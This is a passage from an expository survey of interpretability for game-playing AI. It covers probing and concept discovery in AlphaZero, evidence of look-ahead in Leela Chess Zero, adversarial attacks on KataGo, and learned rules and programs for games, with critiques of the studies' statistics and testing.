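They fitted the probe's weights $w$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing the network, and tested the probe on 30,000 others. A penalty on large weights made the probe rely on relatively few activations.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the concept from the board by itself, and its success would be weak evidence about the network. In noughts and crosses, for example, the board contains all the information needed to count X's pairs, but no weighted sum of the marks can count them, since a pair depends on two marks and an empty square together. Suppose that one layer of a network has a separate activation for each possible pair, which is 1 if X has that pair and 0 if not. There are eight lines with three possible empty squares each, so a simple probe can count the pairs by adding up 24 activations.

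For many chess concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, but much better on a trained AlphaZero network. Once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, probes of the tenth block and later ones accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it arrived at something close to these ideas independently.

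The probes didn't detect some concepts, many of them about pawns. The network may still represent these concepts, since a probe that relies on few activations can miss information spread over many. Probe accuracy tended to stop rising by about the tenth block, so the later blocks seem to compute things that this list of human concepts doesn't describe. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to look for other patterns there and couldn't explain most of what it found.

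### Searching for ideas without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched two late layers of AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players don't have. They used AlphaZero's preferences to find them, because ordinary probes need positions that someone has already labelled with the concept.

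They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a *concept vector* $v$, a list of weights that gives a higher sum along the preferred line than along the rejected ones:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

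Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of a rejected line. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way. Among the vectors that meet the condition, the method chooses the one with the smallest total weight, so that it uses few activations. (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so the search must require some minimum difference too.)

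Imagine a network with only three activations:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| After one move | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| After two moves | 3, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 4 |

The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out the middle number, which is higher in AlphaZero's preferred line both times. The vector doesn't show what that number means.

A vector over 16,384 activations can easily separate a handful of lines, but it may mean nothing in other positions. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn from each vector. They collected more positions in which the vector separated preferred from rejected lines. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

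After 50 passes through a small set of these positions, a student network reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

To test whether a vector was new, Schut and colleagues ran the network on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on the grandmasters' games. This test removed another 27.1%. The filter is reasonable, but it measures how typical a pattern is of human games, so it could keep an idea that players have known for centuries but rarely had a chance to use.

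### Four players and 13 concepts

The grandmasters worked through three phases:

1. They solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

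| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

For the fourth player, the published table gives 7 of 15 and a gain of 6%, which are inconsistent. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives a rise from 38% to 44%, which fits 7 of 16. If 7 of 16 is correct, the four players' combined score rose from 25% to 46%.

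Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. This standard error seems too small. The net gain is 11 puzzles, and the most even results that give this total are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one. Even then, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.32, which would put the gain about 2.7 standard errors above zero (p ≈ 0.02). Less even results would weaken the evidence further. The improvement may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published figures suggest.

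The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think players at this level are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. But the puzzles came from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, and in the published examples the natural human move is wrong. After a dozen of these, a grandmaster could do better just by distrusting their first idea.

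There is some reason to take this seriously, because even the network students learned more from the chosen positions than the concept those positions were meant to teach. Students trained on positions for one concept also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and by more than students trained on random positions.

### A concept that nobody could state

In one of the published puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first. Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and get the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

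In another puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to d2. This prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, right in front of White's own king, which players would normally avoid.

A chess player can follow both plans, but their common idea is much harder to state. The grandmaster who studied this concept explained the queen move well, noting which squares it protects and how it supports the later sacrifice. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit a large share of good chess games, and they concede that it is "not immediately clear what the exact commonality between these examples is". The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

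If the player learned the concept, they learned it as a sense of what to look for, which strong players rely on constantly. Schut and colleagues argue that a new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like an old idea. This could be right, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because a set of positions with nothing important in common would be just as difficult to describe.

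Michie's ultra-strong criterion compares people who have studied a symbolic hypothesis with people who have seen only examples. AlphaZero's hypothesis was a vector, which the grandmasters never saw. They studied examples with solutions, roughly as the control group did in the Island Game. The study therefore has no score for people who were given an explanation, and testing more grandmasters the same way wouldn't provide one.

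The criterion may be too strict here. Coaches often teach chess with puzzles, and choosing good ones takes knowledge. Schut and colleagues chose theirs with a concept vector from AlphaZero, and each came with a line of play that showed where the move led. To measure how much the choice of puzzles helped, one group of players could study puzzles selected with a concept vector, while another studied equally hard puzzles selected at random from AlphaZero's games. This would be a natural next step, since Schut and colleagues made almost the same comparison with networks. Club players might be suitable participants, although the paper's authors suspected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn such ideas.

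### Present but perhaps unused

What the grandmasters learned may not be what drives AlphaZero's play. Suppose a programmer adds a routine that counts pairs to a Q-learning program for noughts and crosses, but the program never uses the result. A probe would find the pair count with perfect accuracy, although the program still chooses every move by its Q-values. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the preprint of McGrath and colleagues' study, states that probing measures correlation and "not causation in any forms".

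Stockfish's "imbalance" score concerns the mix of pieces on each side. Probes could read this score from the early blocks of AlphaZero's network but not from the last block. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of the result from a few Stockfish scores, and imbalance got almost no weight. The network may use imbalance in an intermediate step, but it doesn't seem to affect the forecast directly.

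Concepts also leave a lot of AlphaZero's play unexplained. Probes gave similar results when McGrath and colleagues trained the network again from a different random start. But its opening moves could turn out very differently. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. These are the probabilities that four separately trained networks gave them:

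| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|:-|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

A list of the concepts in the network from run 2 would do little to explain why the network prefers the knight move.

Schut and colleagues' vectors are closer to AlphaZero's decisions, since they separate lines it prefers from lines it rejects. But a vector could do this by tracking something that merely accompanies good play. Better evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the moves change. In the 2023 version of their study, Schut and colleagues strengthened the vectors for human-labelled concepts, and AlphaZero's moves changed. This supports the general method, but not any particular concept the grandmasters studied.

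### Interfering with look-ahead

Researchers have intervened much more thoroughly on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. The version of its network they used has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network plays this well by recognising patterns in the current position or by considering future moves.

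Leela's network is convenient for such a study because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*:

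1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network.
2. They ran Leela on the original and on the changed position, and recorded the activations.
3. They ran it on the original again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how much the probability $p$ of the correct move fell, using the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

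In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing the activations for the square of the player's *next* move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested the other squares, except the one they had changed and the destination of the first move. The most sensitive of these had an average effect of 0.55, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%.

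Jenner and colleagues then looked for how the information travels through the network. In Leela, attention controls how much each square draws on the activations of every other square. One attention unit in the twelfth layer often connects the square of the next move to the square of the current one. They set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, which would take its probability from 50% to below 18%. Removing the unit's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

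Other attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves. "Knight heads", for example, connect squares a knight's move apart. When the next move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's destination, so that the network couldn't use them to work out what the rook would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

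Finally, a probe predicted the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The probe result alone would show only that the information was present, but combined with the interventions it is strong evidence that Leela uses look-ahead in these puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues used an unusual set of puzzles, though. They started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but the weaker network didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives.

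Cruz (2025) extended the tests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one line of play. How it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move emerges partway through Leela's network but isn't the one the network finally chooses. It repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and concludes that learned preferences override look-ahead, rather than look-ahead breaking down. A correct account of look-ahead could therefore still mispredict the network's move.

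MIGO's printed rules also describe a way of looking ahead, and a reader can use them to work out any move they imply and find the cases where they go wrong. For Leela, researchers have identified some of the squares, connections and attention units involved, but Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of the algorithm. Nobody could use these findings to work out Leela's move in a new position. The findings are accurate, but they cover only a small part of Leela's strategy, which is much stronger than MIGO's.

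### Rings that Go programs misjudged

Interventions can test an idea about a network, but someone has to think of the idea first. The best-known flaw in superhuman game programs was found in a different way.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. A *cyclic* group forms a ring around enemy stones. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, can fail to detect that a cyclic group is in danger until it is too late to save it. People handle these positions easily.

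*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found this weakness by training another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program learned to bring about a cyclic group, in which the stones connect in a ring, and capture it. It could win even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move, so more search was not a reliable defence. The researchers examined how KataGo's activations behave on cyclic and ordinary groups only after the attack had worked. A probe would probably not have found the flaw earlier, because nobody had a reason to test for cyclic groups.

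One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs. This may be a better example of people learning from parameters than the grandmaster study. It involved one person and again had no control group, but people don't normally beat these programs, so the player almost certainly learned something. The attack can also be described in words, as letting the opposing program build a ring and then surrounding the ring, but a person had to supply that description after the attacking program had found the method.

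KataGo's developer has tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers. One that again used cyclic groups won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from that attacker as well. Another attacker, which used a larger, more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was now examining 65,536 positions per move.

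The original attack had won more often against the unrepaired program, so the extra training helped. But as of mid-2024 the training had not removed the weakness, and we can't predict from these figures how later versions would do.

Readable strategies can also have hidden flaws, as Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong did, but a computer could prove that the repair to that tree had worked. Go is much more complicated than this version of Pong, and no one has a readable strategy that plays it at KataGo's level. Researchers could test a repair to KataGo only by training another attacker and seeing how often it won.

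## Rules and programs for larger games

The rules that MIGO and MIPlain learned for noughts and crosses are short enough to check by hand. Researchers have also used machine learning to produce rules and programs for chess, video games and newly invented board games, but these take much more work to read and check.

### Chess tactics as logic rules

A chess *tactic* is a short pattern of play that players learn by name, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, use ILP to learn rules of this kind from people's games. With shorter names, their rule for a fork looks like this:

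```
fork(Board, From, To) :-
  move(From, To, Board, Next),
  attacks(To, A, Next),
  attacks(To, B, Next),
  different(A, B).
```

In English, the rule is that a move is a fork if the moved piece then attacks enemy pieces on two different squares. The researchers, not the program, wrote this rule to show how their vocabulary expresses a tactic from chess books. They don't print a learned rule beside it.

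A chess player can read the rule in seconds and see that it doesn't cover whether the opponent can capture the forking piece or whether the attacked pieces are worth winning. For example, a queen that attacks two defended pawns meets every condition, even if a knight can capture it.

*Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) explains the usual ILP task with the way a knight moves. The positive examples $E^+$ include d4 to c6 and d4 to e6, and the negative examples $E^-$ are pairs of squares that a knight's move doesn't connect. The program looks for a hypothesis $H$ that, together with the background knowledge $B$, implies every positive example and no negative one:

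$$H\cup B\models e\ \text{ for all } e\in E^+,\qquad H\cup B\not\models e\ \text{ for all } e\in E^-$$

A few rules can exactly describe how knights move, since they always move in the same way, but beginners don't choose their moves so consistently. Krishnan and colleagues therefore settled for an approximate fit. Their positive examples were moves that beginners played in online games, and their negative examples were moves the beginners didn't play. Popper, an ILP system, searched for rules that cover as many positive examples and as few negative examples as possible. The researchers modified Popper to propose only legal moves and to discard rules that never applied or matched too few of the beginners' moves.

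A tactic gives no move in most positions, so it is only part of a strategy. *Coverage* is the share of positions in which a rule applies. *Divergence* measures how far the rule's moves are from the player's moves in those positions:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|P_A|}{|P|},\qquad \text{divergence}=\frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{(s,a_1)\in P_A}\ \sum_{a_2}\sigma(a_2\mid s)\,d(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $P$ is the set of test positions and $P_A$ the set in which the rule applies. The player's move is $a_1$, the rule gives move $a_2$ in position $s$ with probability $\sigma(a_2\mid s)$, and a chess engine supplies the distance $d$ between the two moves. Suppose a rule applies in two of ten test positions, so its coverage is 0.2. In one it gives the player's move. In the other it gives either the player's move or a move that the engine rates three pawns worse, each with probability 1/2. If $d$ is the difference in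 rating, the divergence is $(0+1.5)/2=0.75$ pawns.

Krishnan and colleagues trained the system on 1,297 pairs of positions and moves and tested it on 100 others. The learned rules imitated beginners better than random play did when the engine Stockfish 14 supplied the distances.

This result is modest because random chess moves are usually terrible, and a rule that applies in 5% of the test positions is judged on only five of them. A rule with low divergence also copies beginners' mistakes, so a player who wanted to improve would need rules learned from stronger players. Krishnan and colleagues leave it to future work to test how well people understand the rules and whether reading them improves anyone's play.

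### Programs for continuous games

Most earlier work on learning game programs used characters that move between squares on a small grid. Krishnan and colleagues also used this setup in a second experiment, with a simulated robot called Karel. They trained a neural network on 50,000 existing programs and had it write new ones. On five of six tasks, the network found a program at least as good as the best from an earlier search method, and it tried at most 63 programs per task, compared with hundreds or thousands for the earlier method.

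Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, moved to 14 games in which characters turn and move freely, including chases, mazes, dodgeball and football. All the programs use one small language, in which a character can measure how far it is to the nearest obstacle in any direction. The researchers gave each of three methods 20 minutes per game:

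- *Symbolic search* builds every program up to a certain size, skips redundant forms such as "not not A", and tests the rest in the game.
- A *coding agent*, which is a language model that can run code, writes programs, tests them and revises them.
- In *agentic sketching*, the coding agent writes a program with one gap, and symbolic search tries every expression up to a certain size that could fill it.

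| Method | Average score (symbolic search = 1) | Programs tested per game |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Symbolic search alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then has to collect it. Symbolic search found a strategy that the coding agent on its own did not find, which is to keep pressing until there is cheese all over the map and only then start collecting.

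The researchers also trained neural networks on the same games. The networks had a higher average score across the games than any of the three methods, mostly because of two games. Agentic sketching beat the networks in ten of the 14 games, lost in three and tied in one. But each game's score was the worst result from 5 to 50 runs. The program search was trying to maximise that score, whereas network training of this kind aims for a high average. In the maze game, the network averaged 7.6 but scored only 2 in its worst run, compared with 8 for the program.

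That maze program is short enough to give in full. In plain English:

- If the way ahead is clear for more than 1.25 units, or the goal is less than twice as far away as the nearest obstacle in its direction, head for the goal.
- Otherwise, go in the direction $d$ with the highest value of

$$\text{clear distance}(d)\times\text{alignment}(d,\text{goal})\times\text{alignment}(d,\text{right of goal})$$

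The threshold is odd because the language has only one number, 2.5, and the program compares it with twice the clear distance. "Right of goal" stands for a longer expression that seems to describe a direction 45 degrees to the right of the goal. The program therefore tends to pass obstacles on the right.

Gumin and colleagues found that the program can escape from narrow dead ends, which they attribute to its preference for long clear distances. The formula suggests why. If alignment is negative for directions that point away, like the cosine of an angle, a move straight back has two negative alignments, and their product is positive. It would then score as well as a move straight ahead with the same clear distance, and higher in a dead end, where there is more room behind. But the program has no memory, so it heads for the goal again as soon as the way ahead is clear. This may explain why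 the researchers found that it can fail in wider dead ends and zigzagging mazes.

This is much more than anyone could get from a network's weights, but getting it takes some patience even when the program is short. The paper prints programs for only two games, both among the three with the smallest sketches. The largest sketch for the maze game had a size of 33, compared with 111 for another game, so the unprinted programs may be much harder to read. Gumin and colleagues call the programs editable, and a designer could easily make the maze character prefer the left. But they report no trial in which anyone edited a program or predicted what it would do.

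### Programs that run but play badly

A language model can also write a whole strategy as code. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, adapt a method that builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly training a neural network to do well against the existing ones. They replace the network with a language model that writes each new strategy as a program. The programs performed about as well as the methods they were compared with. They are also faithful, since people can read the same code that plays the game. Hennes and colleagues call them "inherently interpretable", but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that such claims need testing.

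In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that process images and text. Each model wrote programs for 16 browser games, including Snake, Tetris and Pac-Man. A complete program had to read the screen, summarise what it found and choose the moves. In the main test, the researchers supplied correct code for the first two parts, so that the results depended only on the strategy.

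The scores were scaled so that the best model in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. The average scaled score was 0.335, which shows how the models compared but not how well any of them played. Before scaling, no model averaged more than one point in Flappy Bird, and in Snake, eight of the 12 models with a completed run scored nothing.

The researchers also multiplied each strategy score by a measure of how accurately the model's own code read and summarised the screen, which gave an average of 0.155. Running the programs with that screen-reading code produced far lower scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's strategy score fell from 0.255 to 0.013, and Qwen 3.6 Plus's fell from 0.600 to 0.052.

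Tong and colleagues describe three common failures:

- The code guesses visual details, such as the range of yellows in a character, that don't match the game, so it detects nothing.
- An error in reading the screen breaks everything that depends on it. In Doodle Jump, one model's code read 85% of the details correctly but failed on game-over screens. It then passed on an empty result, and the code for summarising the screen scored 0.
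- The code runs without errors but plays badly. Snake programs chase the food without allowing for the snake's growing body, and Tetris programs don't take rotation into account.

The last failure was the most common one in the strategy code, and simple checks won't catch it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write programs for games about cooperation, blocks dangerous operations and then runs each program for 50 steps to look for errors. The Snake programs ran for hundreds of steps, so they could easily pass such a check. But someone who knows Snake could find the mistake by reading the code, which is an advantage over a network.

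These results may understate what language models can do. Several of the 13 models were small, fast versions, such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model also wrote its strategy in a single round and could retry only to fix syntax errors, whereas Gumin and colleagues' coding agent could test and revise its programs.

### Code for the rules, search for the moves

Instead of a strategy, a language model can write the rules of the game and leave the choice of moves to a search program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, call such code a *code world model*. Their method has four steps:

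1. Play five games at random and record every position, legal move and reward.
2. Give a language model the written rules and the recorded games, and have it write Python functions for the legal moves, the next position, the end of the game and the result.
3. Compare the functions with the recorded games, and have the language model correct any mismatch. Continue until the code passes every test or the budget runs out.
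4. During play, run *Monte Carlo tree search* on the code. The search tries out 1,000 continuations, increasingly favouring moves that have done well so far, and uses the results to choose a move.

The researchers tried this on ten games, four of them invented for the study. For the five games without hidden information, the code was right on at least 99.9% of test moves. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code, and the players that used it beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games.

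Many of these wins were forfeits. Gemini didn't get a list of legal moves, and it forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 in a new variant of chess. It also lost all 200 games of Connect Four, but only three of those were forfeits. Gin rummy is also one of the nine, although the code for it was right on only about 75% of test moves after 500 calls to the language model. The gin rummy player forfeited 94% of its games against a search program that had the real rules.

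Anyone can compare this code with the rulebook, but the code doesn't contain a strategy. As with MIGO, the program's strength comes from search. A reader of the code learns how the pieces move, which the rulebook already explains. To find out why the program chose a move, the reader has to follow its simulations.

Lehrach and colleagues also had the language model write functions that estimate how good a position is. These functions could contain strategic ideas that a player might learn from. The researchers had no correct values to test the functions against, so they chose among them by tournament. The functions improved play in only two games.

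### A verified model that still loses

A code world model that passes its tests matches the real game in the positions those tests covered. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, examined whether this is enough to play well, using the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' study. The game is played on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. It normally ends in a draw if both generals survive for 100 moves, counting both players' moves, but Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces then wins.

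The added rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random players usually lose a general early. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half the games between search programs. In the paper's other measurements, only 28% to 43% of such games lasted 100 moves, so the true share may be lower, but it is still many times higher than in random play.

If a rule affects a proportion $r$ of random games, the probability that none of $N$ independent games reveals it is

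$$P(\text{miss})=(1-r)^N$$

For this rule, a set of 40 random games, about the number in the study's tests, would miss it 36% of the time. A set of five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues recorded, would miss it 88% of the time.

A language model wrote the code 20 times from a rulebook that left out the added rule and 20 times from the full rulebook. Each version that passed its tests then supplied the rules for a search program, which played against the same search program using the real rules. Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written version without the rule. In this table, a draw counts as half a win:

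| Code used by the search program | Versions that passed | Win rate |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| Real rules | not applicable | 49.5% |
| Hand-written, without the added rule | not applicable | 40.4% |
| Language model, incomplete rulebook | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |
| Language model, full rulebook | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |

The hand-written version shows that omitting the rule alone lowers performance by about nine percentage points. This version agreed with the real game in at least 98% of the positions that the search visited, but the few errors were in positions that decide games. The language model's incomplete versions did even worse, perhaps because they had other small flaws. Incomplete code failed whenever the added rule decided a test game, so the nine versions that passed had all been tested on games that the rule did not decide.

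The danger in this experiment was created deliberately by removing a rule from the rulebook. Rules that strongly affect good play but rarely come up in random play may also be uncommon. Aguilar Martín tried several extra rules for Connect Four, and every one that strongly affected good play also came up often in random play.

Repairing the code with examples was surprisingly hard. In one experiment, the language model saw the expected result next to its own result for positions where the rule applied. All 12 attempts still left the rule out, though nine corrected everything else. A model from another company noticed the mismatch but concluded that calling the game a draw "already matched the specification". Someone who checked the code against the incomplete rulebook would have reached the same conclusion.

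### What it takes to check a program

Readers can spot a mistake in a strategy if they know enough to recognise it. For example, they can see that the Snake programs don't account for the snake's body. But they would have to know the real game from another source to notice the missing rule in the chess variant.

Tests can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. Aguilar Martín proves a limit on what they can miss, for code that infers hidden information, and the same reasoning applies to other code. If a program passes $N$ independent test games, then with 95% confidence

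$$\text{share of games that would reveal an error}\le\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

For 40 games the limit is 7.5%, so passing them does not rule out an error that occurs in 2.5% of games. The test games must also be different from those the language model used to correct its code. The limit applies only to games played in the same way as the test games, so passing random games is weak evidence that the code works for competent play.

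Aguilar Martín built an extreme example, a game in which two players have to survive 16 moves between them and then guess each other's hidden type. Random players both survive in only one game in 65,536, but good players always do. A program with a deliberate error in the final round showed no mismatches in 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent players exposed the error. Lehrach and colleagues included games played by search programs when they measured the accuracy of their finished code, but not in the tests they used to correct it.

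In a small game, a computer can check every position. Aguilar Martín compared a language model's code for noughts and crosses with the real rules in all 5,478 positions that can occur and for all 16,167 moves between them. The code's only errors were in 880 finished positions, where it still listed legal moves that a search program would not use. Checking every move against its minimax value would also find every losing move that MIGO's drawing rules accept. But the number of positions grows quickly, and Trike, another board game in the study, has more than three million on a fairly small board.

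A proof can cover every position without listing them all, as it did for the decision tree in simplified Pong. Such a proof requires exact rules and a precise statement of what the program should achieve. "The paddle never misses the ball" is precise enough, but good play in football is much harder to define exactly. If the rules used in the proof are incomplete, its conclusion may not hold in the real game. For example, the code that went on to lose could have been proved correct under the incomplete rulebook.
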